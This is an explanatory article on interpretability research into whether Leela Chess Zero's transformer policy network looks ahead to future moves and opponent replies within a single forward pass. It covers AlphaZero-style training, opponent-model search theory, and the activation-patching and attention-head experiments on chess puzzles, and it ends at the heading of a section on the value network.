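# Learned look-ahead and predicted opponent replies in chess-playing neural networks

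## How a chess network picks a move without searching

Chess engines have traditionally chosen moves by search, which means working out where many different lines of play lead and comparing them. Some neural networks now play strong chess without search. Such a network takes in the position and runs once from input to output (a *forward pass*), giving a probability for every legal move. The program plays the move with the highest probability. Since 2024, researchers have examined the inside of one such network, from the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, to find out whether it looks ahead in some form within that single pass, and whether any look-ahead covers only the player's own later moves or the opponent's replies as well.

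A puzzle in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) shows why it is difficult to pick a move without searching. White is to play and has exactly one winning move, knight to g6, where a black pawn can take the knight. Black's only reply is to take it, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

If play stopped after the capture, White would simply have lost a knight. White also can't skip the sacrifice and play the rook to h4 immediately, because the knight move is the only winning move. The knight move therefore works only because of two later moves, Black's capture and White's rook move to h4. A network that finds the knight move in a single pass may somehow take those two moves into account, or it may have learned from a very large number of training positions that roughly similar sacrifices tend to win. Most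 of the research on the subject tries to distinguish between these two explanations.

A *move* here means one turn by one side, which chess players call a ply. In this puzzle, the knight's jump is the 1st move, the pawn's capture is the 2nd and the rook's mate is the 3rd. Together they form the *principal variation*, the line of best moves for both sides. The *target square* of a move is the square where the piece lands, which is g6 for the 1st and 2nd moves and h4 for the 3rd. *Look-ahead* means representing particular future moves and using them to choose the present one. It requires less than search, because a player can look ahead along one line without comparing it to any other.

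### The AlphaZero recipe

Leela descends from AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it one neural network with two outputs. For a position s, the network f computes

(p, v) = f(s)

where p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a number that estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The part that produces p is the *policy network* and the part that produces v is the *value network*, though the two share most of their layers. At the start both outputs are worthless, because the network's parameters begin as random numbers.

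In its training games AlphaZero does not simply play the policy's favourite move. It first runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, set out the version that Leela uses. For every move a in a position s, the search stores the policy's probability P(s,a), the number of visits N(s,a) it has paid to that move, and the average value Q(s,a) of everything it has evaluated below it. Each round starts from the current position and follows, at every step, the move with the highest

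Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

where the sum runs over all moves b in the position and c grows slowly with the number of visits. The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second favours moves that the policy rates highly and the search has seldom tried. When a round arrives at a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the resulting value travels back up the path with its sign switched at each move, because what is good for White is bad for Black. Checkmates and draws need no network; the rules settle their value.

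In the g6 puzzle, such a search would eventually try the knight move, then the pawn's capture, then the rook to h4, which is mate. The mate counts as +1 for White's rook move, −1 for Black's capture and +1 for the knight move. This raises the knight move's average, so more and more of the later rounds explore that branch.

Traditional engines such as Stockfish use *minimax*: they value a move by assuming that the opponent answers with the reply worst for the player. AlphaZero instead averages the network's evaluations of the positions it searches after a move. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging lets the network's errors cancel out, whereas minimax would pass the largest error up to the root of the tree. In practice, though, the average drifts towards the minimax value, because AlphaZero uses the same rule to select both sides' moves in the tree, so its visits concentrate on replies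 that favour the opponent.

AlphaZero ran 800 of these rounds for each move, converted the visit counts at the top of the tree into a probability distribution π, and drew its move from that. It played both sides of every game this way. Once a game ended with result z, training adjusted the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + λ‖θ‖²

The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises the policy for differing from the search's distribution over moves, and the third, weighted by a small constant λ, penalises large parameters. The updated network then guided the search in the next games, 44 million of them for chess. Search finds better moves than the policy would have played, and the policy learns to produce them without searching.

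The policy's training target is only a distribution over moves in the current position. For the g6 puzzle, it would put most of its weight on the knight move and would include neither the pawn's capture nor the rook's mate. (The same engine played both sides in the training games, so it also chose the replies.) If a network trained like this represents the second or third move internally, it does so because that helps it predict the first.

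### The Leela network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source re-creation of AlphaZero. Jenner and colleagues studied its T82-768x15x24h network, the strongest one the project officially supported when they began. The project trained this network by supervised learning on searches that an earlier model had carried out, rather than through its own self-play.

The shortcut saves computation. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) explains that generating the games takes by far the most computation in the AlphaZero process, with hundreds of network evaluations for every position. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reports that a somewhat later network of the same family was trained on 500 million stored games of roughly 200 positions each, generated by an older model that examined 600 positions per move. Early experiments in that paper found no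 loss of quality from using a fixed set of games. The training objective stays close to AlphaZero's because the policy still learns to match the outcome of a search.

Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture that also underlies large language models, but its tokens are the 64 squares of the board instead of pieces of text. At each of its 15 layers, every square has its own list of 768 numbers, called its *activations*. Researchers chose this network largely because they can examine what it has computed on a particular square, such as g6 or h4. Jenner and colleagues report that it has 109 million parameters, while Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million for a network of the same name. This difference does not affect any of the findings.

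For each square, the input records what kind of piece stands there and whether it belongs to the side to move or to the opponent. The piece encoding does not record whether a piece is White or Black, and the board is turned so that the side to move is always at the same edge. A sacrifice by Black therefore has the same piece encoding as its mirror image played by White. Because the input already separates the player's pieces from the opponent's, finding that distinction inside the network would not be a discovery.

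The rest of the input covers castling rights, repetitions and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Each square also carries a fixed list of the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The original network also receives the seven previous positions. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned a version that doesn't use them, because their experiments alter positions slightly and an altered position has no natural history. They report that this version plays as well as the original. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) uses the fine-tuned version, while Sandmann and colleagues mostly keep the original. Past positions could matter for questions about the opponent, since the last move may help show what the other side is threatening. Neither version receives the opponent's rating, name or any other description of them.

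Each layer first moves information between squares, then processes each square separately. *Attention heads* move the information, with 24 heads in each layer and 360 in all. Each head computes a weight for every ordered pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096 weights), which determines how much information one square takes from the other. Information can move between any two squares in one step, even between opposite corners. The literature labels heads by layer and number, so L12H12 is head 12 of layer 12. Leela also has an unusual module called smolgen, which adjusts the attention weights based on the whole position.

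After the last layer the network turns each square's activations into two vectors, one for the square as the start of a move and one for the square as its end. The score of a move from square i to square j is the product of the two:

score(i → j) = source_i · target_j

The program discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. Pawn promotions need some extra computation. A separate value output combines information from all 64 squares into the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss.

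Under this scoring rule, the score of the knight move in the puzzle depends only on the final activations of two squares, the one the knight leaves and g6. The mate happens on h4, so whatever the network computes there about the rook must reach one of those two squares before the end to affect the choice. Jenner and colleagues set out to interrupt this transfer of information.

The studies measure the effect of such an interruption as a change in the *log odds* of the correct move. If the network gives that move probability p, its log odds are log(p / (1 − p)), with the natural logarithm. In one of their experiments, Jenner and colleagues measured an average reduction of 1.88. A reduction of that size takes a move from 50%, where the log odds are 0, to 1 / (1 + e^1.88), or about 13%. It takes a move from 90% to about 58%. The drop in percentage points therefore depends on the starting probability,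 even when the drop in log odds is the same.

### Playing strength without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network can play chess without search. They took 10 million human games, had Stockfish estimate the winning chances of every legal move in every position, and trained a 270-million-parameter transformer to predict those estimates. They also ran Leela and AlphaZero with and without search. The table compares their results with those for Leela-CF, a 191-million-parameter network from the *Chessformer* work. Ratings are in Elo, the usual scale for chess. Both tournaments fix the 270-million-parameter network at 2299, so the ratings are roughly comparable. A puzzle counts as solved only if the program finds all the player's moves.

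| Player | How it picks a move | Elo | Puzzles solved | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy | one pass | 1777 | 56.1% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela T82, policy | one pass | 2292 | 88.6% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela T82, value | one pass per legal move | 2418 | 95.9% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| Leela T82 with search | 400 search rounds | 2858 | 99.6% | Ruoss and colleagues |
| 270M transformer | one pass per legal move | 2299 | 95.4% | Ruoss and colleagues |
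| Leela-CF, policy | one pass | 2374 | 93.5% | Monroe and colleagues |
| Leela-CF, value | one pass per legal move | 2466 | 97.2% | Monroe and colleagues |

Ruoss and colleagues describe T82 as a convolutional network, an older design, but the other studies describe it as a transformer. The project had not published the architecture when Ruoss and colleagues wrote their paper. The strength still matches, as Sandmann and colleagues measured 2268 for the policy of their T82 network.

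The players "without search" in this table choose moves in two ways. The value players make each legal move in turn, run the network on the resulting position and keep the move with the best forecast, which Monroe and Chalmers describe as emulating a search of depth one. Only the policy players choose in a single pass, and the claims about look-ahead inside the network mainly concern them. They are strong, but search makes them much stronger. T82 with 400 search rounds is rated 566 points above its policy alone, so it should score about 96% against it.

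Ratings from public games are harder to interpret. The 270-million-parameter network reached 2895 in blitz against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that humans resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more. Jenner and colleagues cite a Lichess account that used only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network and was rated above 2600. The account that Sandmann and colleagues ran with T82 reached 2099 in blitz and 2237 in slower games. A cautious conclusion is that T82 plays far better in a single pass than most amateurs but worse than the best humans.

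T82 is no longer Leela's best network. Leela Chess Zero's *Best Networks* page still offers a version of it for download, but the project enters a larger network, BT4, in engine competitions. Monroe and colleagues report that Leela configurations combining the newer transformers with search have beaten Stockfish in several online tournaments, including the final of the TCEC Cup 11.

A network without search also starts afresh at every turn. When White comes to play the rook to h4, the network receives the new position and keeps nothing from the pass that chose the knight move. This can cause trouble in won positions. Ruoss and colleagues show a game in which their 9-million-parameter network could force mate in three but instead began a mate in five, because its training had scored both as a certain win. Nothing guaranteed that it would continue with the same mate on the next turn, and their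 networks sometimes switched between winning plans until the game was drawn or even lost. To prevent this, the team let Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all looked winning.

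## Best reply and player model: the difference in theory

A program that looks more than one move ahead has to fill in the opponent's moves. It can assume the opponent's strongest answer, the *best reply*, or predict what this particular opponent would play. Predicting requires a *player model*, a representation of how a certain player or kind of player chooses moves. The two methods often give the same reply. In the g6 puzzle, Black has only one reply, so a beginner and a world champion would both take the knight. The methods differ only where a real opponent might not play the best reply, and this difference can change which move the program recommends to the player.

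### The minimax recursion

Chess is a game of perfect information, because both sides can see everything that affects play. It is also zero-sum, because whatever one side gains the other loses. Donkers (2003), in *Searching with Opponent Models*, defines the value of a position in such games by working backwards from the end. Write s + m for the position that arises when someone plays move m in position s. The value of s to the player is then

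v(s) = V(s), if the game is over

v(s) = max_m v(s + m), if the player is to move

v(s) = min_m v(s + m), if the opponent is to move

where V(s) is the result of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The best reply is a move that reaches the minimum in the last line:

best reply(s) = argmin_m v(s + m)

Nothing here describes the opponent. The rules determine which moves are legal and what each final position is worth, so the position alone determines the best reply. (The position has to include whatever the rules depend on, such as castling rights and earlier repetitions.)

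A position can have more than one best reply. Donkers gives the example of a game with five matches, in which two players take turns removing one, two or three, and whoever takes the last match wins. The first player wins by taking one match. All three replies then lose, so they are equally good. The same problem arises in chess puzzles, because every reply loses once the player has found the only winning move. Choosing a single best reply requires a finer scale than win, draw and loss. Donkers mentions one that scores a win after n moves as 1000 − n and a loss as −1000 + n, so the best reply is the one that delays the loss longest.

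No computer can follow the recursion to the end of a normal chess game, so engines stop at some depth and use an estimate, called an evaluation, in place of V. Two engines with different evaluations may therefore choose different moves as the best reply. The correct answer depends only on the position, even if neither engine finds it, so knowing who the opponent is would not help to determine it.

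A program using minimax can base its moves on the opponent's best replies without expecting the opponent to find them. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2024), in *Opponent-Model Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, define the corresponding value as the largest payoff that a player can guarantee however the opponent plays. David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch described what minimax assumes about the opponent in two ways. In *The M\* Algorithm* (1994), they complained that programs play the same way against a novice as against an expert, because minimax assumes that the opponent uses the player's own strategy. In *Incorporating Opponent Models into Adversary Search* (1996), they wrote that minimax assumes no knowledge of how the opponent decides. Both descriptions fit the formula, but the second is more useful here because it doesn't imply a prediction about the opponent's play.

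### Opponent-model search

Research groups in Maastricht and Haifa independently developed a method for using such expectations in 1993. The Maastricht group named it in *Opponent-model search* (Iida, Uiterwijk and van den Herik, 1993). The method uses two evaluations, V₁ for the player and V₂ for the opponent. Both measure how good a position is for the player, so the opponent looks for low numbers. When the opponent is to move, the program first works out which reply r the opponent would choose:

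r = argmin_m v₂(s + m)

where v₂ comes from an ordinary minimax search with V₂. It then values that reply by the player's own standards:

v₁(s) = v₁(s + r)

When the player is to move, v₁ is the maximum over the player's moves, as before. At positions where the search stops, v₁ equals V₁. The opponent's evaluation thus determines the reply, and the player's evaluation determines the value of that reply.

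If V₁ and V₂ are the same function, the chosen reply also minimises v₁, and the method reduces to minimax. From the opponent's side, the opponent's score is −V₂, so minimax is the special case in which the two sides' evaluations are exact opposites. In a zero-sum game, the two sides' final results are always exact opposites, but their estimates of an unfinished position need not be.

Suppose the player can choose between moves A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The opponent does not see how strong the first reply to A is, perhaps because its point only becomes clear several moves later.

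| Player's move | Opponent's reply | Worth to the player (V₁) | Opponent's estimate (V₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 0 | +6 |
| A | second | +5 | +5 |
| B | first | +1 | +1 |
| B | second | +2 | +2 |

Minimax values A at 0 and B at +1, so it picks B. Opponent-model search predicts the second reply to A, because +5 looks better to this opponent than +6. It predicts the first reply to B. It therefore values A at +5 and B at +1, and picks A.

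If the model is right, the player gains 4 points over minimax, but if the opponent finds the first reply, the player gets 0 instead of the 1 that B guarantees. A is therefore better on average if the opponent overlooks that reply more than one time in five. An opponent who is equally careless everywhere would also sometimes miss the better reply to B, with the same probability e. A is then worth 5e on average and B is worth 1 + e, so A is better once e exceeds one in four.

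This can happen even if the opponent has no unusual preferences. Iida, Uiterwijk and colleagues (1993) point out that an impetuous opponent has the same handicap as one who searches less deeply. But a player model can help only when the opponent makes moves that are mistakes according to the player's own evaluation, V₁. If the opponent always picks the reply that V₁ ranks as best, opponent-model search gives the same value as minimax.

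Opponent-model search can also fail when the model of the opponent is perfect. Donkers, van den Herik and Uiterwijk (2004), in *Opponent-Model Search in Bao* (Bao is an East African board game), warn against positions that the player overestimates and the opponent judges correctly. Suppose the second reply to A is actually worth −3 to the player, and the opponent can see this. The player predicts the reply correctly but mistakes a strong move for a blunder, so it chooses A. Minimax with the same faulty evaluation would have avoided A because of the first reply. This is why the original method assumes that the player evaluates positions better than the opponent, in addition to knowing the opponent's evaluation function and search depth.

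Models of this kind can be nested. Carmel and Markovitch define a player as a strategy together with a model of the opponent, who is also a player with a strategy and possibly a model. Li and colleagues use a much simpler model, which gives the probability of each move in each position but not the reasons for the move. Once the player knows these probabilities, the game becomes a single-player problem in which the opponent's turns are chance events. A player model therefore need not involve beliefs or aims, which matters when comparing it with how people understand one another.

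### Why training rewards a network for encoding replies

The policy network's training target lists only moves for the current position, but the opponent's replies affect the numbers in it. Suppose AlphaZero's search examines moves A and B from the example, with the same values. If it first divides its visits evenly between the two replies to each move, A averages 2.5 and B averages 1.5, so A looks better. But the search gradually shifts its visits below A to the opponent's better reply, which is worth 0. Once fewer than one in five go to the reply worth +5, A's average is below 1, the least that B can be worth. The search then mostly explores B, and with enough rounds B has the most visits in the final target.

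In a nearly identical position, one pawn stands on a different square and the first reply to A is illegal. A is then worth +5, and the target favours A. Suppose the target is 90% for B in the original position and 90% for A in the altered one, with no other moves to consider. A network that cannot tell the two positions apart does best by giving each move 50%, for a policy loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, per position. A network that can tell them apart can match both targets and reduce the loss to about 0.33. Training therefore rewards any internal feature that tracks whether the first reply works. The feature could represent the reply as a future move, or it could represent something much simpler, such as whether a certain square has a defender.

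The replies behind these numbers are usually good because the same network and search play both sides. The opponent is about as strong as the player but has the same faults. The search tries a reply early only if the policy gives it a reasonable probability. In a position with 400 visits, the formula in the previous section gives an untried reply an exploration bonus of 2c if its policy probability is 10%, but only 0.02c if it is 0.1%. A strong reply with such a low probability may never get a visit, and the target will then favor A as if the reply did not exist. Sandmann and colleagues note more generally that the network can learn in training only from what its existing preferences allow the search to find.

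Self-play corrects many of these oversights. If AlphaZero plays A in a training game, the next search starts from the position after A and is devoted entirely to the opponent's options. If that search finds the reply, the policy learns to play it, and later searches that consider A will give the reply more weight. The oversights most likely to survive are those that the search also makes when it starts from the opponent's side. T82's training games were generated by an earlier model, so the faults in its targets are that model's, and T82 may not share all of them.

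A move's average value in the search is also similar in form to a calculation with a player model. Apart from the network's first evaluation of the position after the move, it is the average of the replies' values, weighted by each reply's share of the visits. Donkers describes a method for playing against fallible opponents, published by Reibman and Ballard in 1983, that similarly weights each reply by the chance that the opponent will choose it. In AlphaZero, these weights on the replies come from the search's need to explore. Still, as long as weak replies receive some visits, the target gives a little credit to moves that offer the opponent chances to go wrong.

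### Three explanations and their predictions

Suppose a network finds the knight move in the g6 puzzle, and its activations contain information about the pawn's capture and the rook's mate. At least three kinds of computation could produce both the move and these activations.

The network may have stored patterns that span several moves, including the opponent's reply and the follow-up. In the smothered mate, for example, White gives up the queen next to the black king, a rook has to capture it, and a knight then mates. An experienced player recognises the arrangement of the pieces and plays the queen move without calculating. Jenner and colleagues contrast look-ahead with rules of thumb of this kind, such as playing a knight fork because of how it looks on the board.

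Alternatively, the network may look ahead through best replies. It would then have a general mechanism for working out what a piece could do after a move, which reply is strongest and what that reply allows next. This mechanism would work even on combinations of pieces and squares that never appeared in training.

The network may instead contain a player model, which represents what a certain kind of opponent tends to play. Leela gets no description of its opponent, so the simplest player model it could have learned is one of the engine in its training games. That model's prediction, like the best reply, would depend only on the position, and the two would differ only where the engine tends to err.

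The table lists what each explanation predicts for three kinds of test. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given fact, such as the next reply, from a network's activations. In an intervention, researchers change some activations and measure how the output changes.

| Explanation | Probes | Interventions | Unusual positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored patterns | Later moves are readable in common combinations but much less so in rare ones | Disturbing a square in the pattern weakens the first move, but inserting a different reply does not produce a suitable new follow-up | The network plays the usual move even when a small detail spoils the combination |
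| Look-ahead through best replies | The strongest reply is readable, including in unfamiliar positions | Inserting a different reply changes the follow-up, and the first move if necessary | Success depends more on the length of the line than on how familiar it looks |
| Player model | The modelled player's usual reply is readable, even where the network's own evaluation prefers another | Changing what the network represents about the opponent changes the expected reply, while the evaluation of each resulting position stays the same | The network chooses a risky move like A where the modelled player tends to err |

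Probes are the weakest of these tests, because reading a move from the activations does not show how the network computed it. Their results also depend on the training labels, since a probe trained on the moves of principal variations learns to find best replies. A player model would be easier to detect with a probe trained on the replies that a particular kind of opponent chose in positions where those replies were not the best.

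Suppose the network correctly prefers B, and an experiment erases its information about the first reply to B. Only the reply worth +2 remains, so B looks better than before and its log odds should not fall. Jenner and colleagues also raise the possibility that suppressing the opponent's best response does not make the player's first move any worse. Erasing the first reply to A would hurt the network's choice more, because A would appear to be worth +5 and could overtake B. If the network looks ahead through best replies, the most important replies should therefore often be those that refute tempting alternatives, and these replies are not in the principal variation. The g6 puzzle is different, because White's follow-up depends on Black's capture. If the network lost track of the capture, it might also miss the rook's mate.

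Slightly altered positions are a good way to test for stored patterns. Jenner and colleagues look for small changes to the board that should greatly affect a system that looks ahead but have very little effect on a shallow rule. But a defender of the pattern explanation can respond to any result that favors look-ahead by proposing a more detailed pattern with another exception. With enough exceptions, a collection of patterns would give the same answers as look-ahead. The pattern explanation makes firm predictions only if it is limited to patterns that could have been common in the training games.

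It is harder to distinguish a player model from look-ahead that makes mistakes. A network that encodes an inferior reply may be predicting an opponent's error, or it may have misjudged the position. In the notation of opponent-model search, a network that uses one evaluation for both sides is doing a form of minimax, however poor the evaluation is. A player model needs something that functions as a separate evaluation for the opponent, V₂. The most informative positions are therefore those in which the network encodes one reply but evaluates another as stronger when its value output is computed for the position after each reply. Even this would not be conclusive, because the extra runs give the network more computation than it had when it encoded the reply.

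A more direct test would keep the current position fixed and change the evidence about the opponent. The original T82 network also receives earlier positions as input, and these could show that the opponent has just made several poor moves. Apart from the rules on repetition, the best reply does not depend on this history, but a player model could use it to predict further mistakes. Leela's training did little to encourage such a model, because the opponent never changed.

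## Interventions on the player's own future move

The first experiments on look-ahead in Leela concerned the player's own follow-up, the 3rd move. If T82 chooses the knight's jump to g6 because of the rook's mate on h4, it must compute something about the rook's move during the forward pass, and damaging that computation should make the knight move less likely. Jenner and colleagues tested this by changing small parts of the network's activations while it processed a puzzle. Damage almost anywhere can make a network play worse, though, so a drop in the knight move's probability is weak evidence of look-ahead unless similar damage elsewhere has a much smaller effect. The experiment therefore depends heavily on the researchers' choice of positions and comparisons.

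### Selecting the puzzles

The team started with 900,000 tactics puzzles from Lichess. Software extracts these from games between humans. The side to move always has an advantage that only one move preserves, and each puzzle comes with its principal variation, which in this set has at least three moves. Many of the puzzles are still easy to solve by rules of thumb. To remove those, the team used a much weaker network, Little Demon 2, which has 390,000 parameters compared to T82's 109 million. A puzzle stayed in the dataset only if the two networks gave the moves of the principal variation these probabilities:

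| Network | Moves | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Little Demon 2 | every move by the player | at most 10% |
| T82 | every move by the player | at least 50% |
| Little Demon 2 | the opponent's reply | at least 50% |

The 10% limit removes any puzzle in which the weak network comes close to finding even one of the player's moves. T82 has to find them all because the experiments look for a particular continuation inside the network. If T82 gets a puzzle wrong, it may be representing any one of many wrong lines, and the researchers would not know which to look for. The condition on the opponent's reply has a similar purpose. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Jenner explained that if the opponent had two good replies, the player's follow-up would depend on which one the opponent picked.

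About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set, met all the conditions. (Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same criteria and got 23,601.) Most of the discarded puzzles were too easy for the weak network. Jenner and colleagues say that they set the thresholds after looking at a few puzzles and did not tune them on the experimental results. They could have used Lichess's difficulty ratings instead, but those come from people's attempts, and a puzzle that is hard for people isn't necessarily hard for a network.

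The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the 1st and 2nd moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. Usually this happens because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as in the g6 puzzle. The study's averages therefore mostly describe sacrifices. The effects are generally much weaker in the other 17%.

### Selecting the altered positions

Activation patching replaces some of the network's activations with those from an altered position. If the two positions were very different, most activations would differ too, and replacing almost any of them could change the output. Jenner and colleagues therefore wanted positions that differ in one detail. They also wanted that detail to matter for a reason a simple rule would not capture.

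For each puzzle, a program generated a few hundred candidates. Each candidate had one change: a new pawn of either colour on an empty square, a missing pawn, or a piece other than a pawn on a different square. The program threw out illegal positions and kept only candidates that passed three tests:

- T82 gives the original best move a probability below 10%. If the move were still good in the altered position, patching would have no reason to make it less likely.
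- The weak network's log odds for that move fall by no more than 0.2, which would take a probability of 10% to about 8%. A larger fall often has an obvious cause, such as a new enemy pawn that attacks the target square.
- T82's value output does not improve by more than 0.1, counted as the probability of a win minus that of a loss. A larger improvement often means that the change has created a much better move elsewhere, for instance by putting the opponent's queen where the player can take it.

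From the remaining candidates, the program picked the one that least changed the weak network's probabilities across all moves. It calculated the change using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

In the g6 puzzle, the altered square is h6, which lies between h4 and Black's king on h8, so a piece there would block the rook's check. White could still play the knight to g6 and Black could still take it, but White would then be a knight down with no mate.

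The method produces pairs of positions for which the weak network gives similar outputs and T82 gives very different ones. Differences in T82's activations within a pair should therefore involve whatever T82 computes that the weak network can't. That could be look-ahead, but T82 has almost 300 times as many parameters, so it could also have learned more patterns and more exceptions to them.

The team first tried giving the original T82 network blank, repeated or invented earlier positions. Its output usually stayed about the same but changed a lot in some cases, and they could not explain why. They later fine-tuned T82 to work without earlier positions.

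### Replacing the activations on one square

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Run T82 on the altered position and store its activations.
2. Run T82 on the original position, up to a chosen layer.
3. On one square, replace the 768 numbers at that layer with the stored numbers for the same square and layer.
4. Continue the pass as normal and measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall.

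With 15 layers and 64 squares, there are 960 such interventions for every puzzle.

Replacing a square's activations has an effect only if they differ between the two runs and the later layers use that difference. In the g6 puzzle, the two inputs differ only on h6, so swapping the h4 activations at the input would do nothing. If swapping them at layer 10 makes the knight move less likely, then information about the change on h6 has reached h4 by that layer, and the later layers use it.

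Jenner and colleagues found that patching the 3rd move's target square at layer 10 lowers the log odds of the correct 1st move by 1.88 on average, with a statistical error of 0.04. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the other 61 squares, excluding the altered square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves. These largest effects average 0.55. A reduction of that size would lower a move's probability from 50% to only about 37%.

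The comparison favors the other squares, because it uses whichever of them has the largest effect in each puzzle, while the 3rd move's target is determined in advance by the puzzle's solution. Jenner told Filan that this makes it unlikely that the target squares just happen to matter for some simpler reason.

Replacing all 64 squares at layer 10 would give a comparison for the reduction of 1.88. The rest of the pass would then essentially be the one for the altered position, in which the correct move gets less than 10%. For a move that starts at 50%, the reduction would be at least ln 9, or about 2.2, and it would be larger for moves that start higher. A single square therefore accounts for a large part of the difference. A reduction of 1.88 would still leave a move that starts at 95% with about 74%, and the program would still play it, so the effect does not imply that the network usually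 changes its move.

The most important square changes with depth. In the early layers it is the altered square (h6 in the example), because nearly all the information about the change is still there. Around layers 10 and 11, the 3rd move's target (h4) becomes important. After layer 12, the 1st move's target (g6) dominates. Jenner and colleagues expected the beginning and end of this sequence, because the network is built so that the change enters at the altered square and the score of the knight move depends directly on g6. The design does not require the information to pass through h4.

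The researchers had guessed before the experiment that T82 would store a future move on its starting or target square, because the policy output uses these two squares for the present move. Only the target squares mattered much, and the study doesn't explain why. For the 1st move, too, only the target square mattered much, even though both of its squares contribute to the score. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* also finds negligible effects for starting squares. The target square of the 2nd move has no effect comparable to that of the 3rd.

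These results are hard to explain with a rule based only on the knight's jump and the pieces around g6, because such a rule would not need information from h4. A stored pattern covering the whole combination could also need that information, since the rook can mate only if h4 is available and the file is open.

### A head that connects the 3rd move to the 1st

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each attention head in turn to find out how the information on h4 reaches g6. Patching L12H12 had a much larger average effect than patching any other head.

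In head L12H12, the weight for information moving from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's target square is often large, and in 29.8% of the puzzles it is the largest of the head's 4,096 weights. In the g6 puzzle, this is the weight from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", since the information goes from a later move to an earlier one.

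To test this, they set that single weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to take it from 50% to 18%. That is a remarkably large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights (360 × 4,096). Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect. The timing also fits the patching results, in which the important information is on the 3rd move's target around layers 10 and 11 and on the 1st move's target after layer 12.

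In most puzzles, though, removing this weight has an effect of less than 1.5. In those cases, the information may take other routes, or the network may depend on it less. Jenner and colleagues expect that other heads also carry information from later moves to earlier ones.

L12H12 is also specialised. In the puzzles where the 1st and 2nd moves land on different squares, the result is reversed, and removing the other 4,095 weights has a larger effect than removing the single one. The head may have a different function in those puzzles, although patching it has much less effect there. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* divides the same puzzles more finely. Patching L12H12 has an effect of 0.73 when the first two moves share a square and the 3rd lands elsewhere, and a smaller effect in the other groups. If all three moves land on the same square, L11H10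 and L11H13 are more important. When all three land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

The weight also matters in some puzzles that T82 fails to solve. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the test on forgotten puzzles, where the correct move leads at a middle layer but not in the final output. Removing the weight again caused a drop of more than 1.5 in over 10% of them. They used the same network, so this does not show that other networks have a similar head.

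### Heads that follow the movement of pieces

A network that looks ahead to the rook's arrival on h4 would also need to compute what the rook does there. Jenner and colleagues looked for components that could help with this and found attention heads whose weights resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. In a knight head, for example, information moves mainly between squares a knight's move apart. The researchers inspected the weights in randomly chosen positions and identified 22 knight heads, 27 bishop heads and 29 rook heads, which are spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers and make up more than a fifth of all the heads.

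The team left out king, pawn and queen heads. King heads are hard to study because few puzzles in the dataset begin with a king move. Pawns move differently when they capture, and different heads seem to handle the two cases. T82 has at most a handful of queen heads, and the team suspects that it mostly handles queens by combining rook and bishop heads.

Any chess network has to determine which pieces currently attack which squares, so these heads are evidence of look-ahead only if the network also uses them for a piece that has not yet moved.

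Jenner and colleagues blocked the information that leaves the 3rd move's target square through the attention heads for the piece making that move. If a rook moves from d4 to h4, for example, they would set to zero every weight in the 29 rook heads that carries information from h4, except information going to d4, so that the network could still consider the move itself. This should hide what the rook does once on h4, such as giving check along the file.

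The g6 puzzle illustrates the method but is not among the puzzles used to measure the effect. Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond the 3rd move, so that the network had further consequences of that move to compute. In 60% of these puzzles, the intervention lowered the log odds of the best move by at least 1.5.

For a rook on h4, the intervention changes 63 weights in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 weights in all. The controls are important because this is far broader than removing one weight from L12H12. When the team blocked information from the same square through the heads for the other two piece types, the effect was small. For a rook move, that control involves 49 heads instead of 29, so the number of heads cannot explain the difference. Blocking information from a random square also had little effect. The damage is large only when both the square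 and the piece type match the 3rd move.

The experiment does not show exactly what information the heads carry from that square. Unless the 3rd move starts from the 1st move's target, the blocked weights also include those that carry information directly from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's. Some of the loss could therefore come from cutting this route back to the 1st move, rather than from hiding the consequences of the 3rd. Jenner and colleagues also note that these heads probably have many simpler functions unrelated to look-ahead. But if the network used them only for the pieces' present positions, it probably would not depend so heavily on rook-like connections from a square the rook has not yet reached.

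### The same interventions measured on the value network

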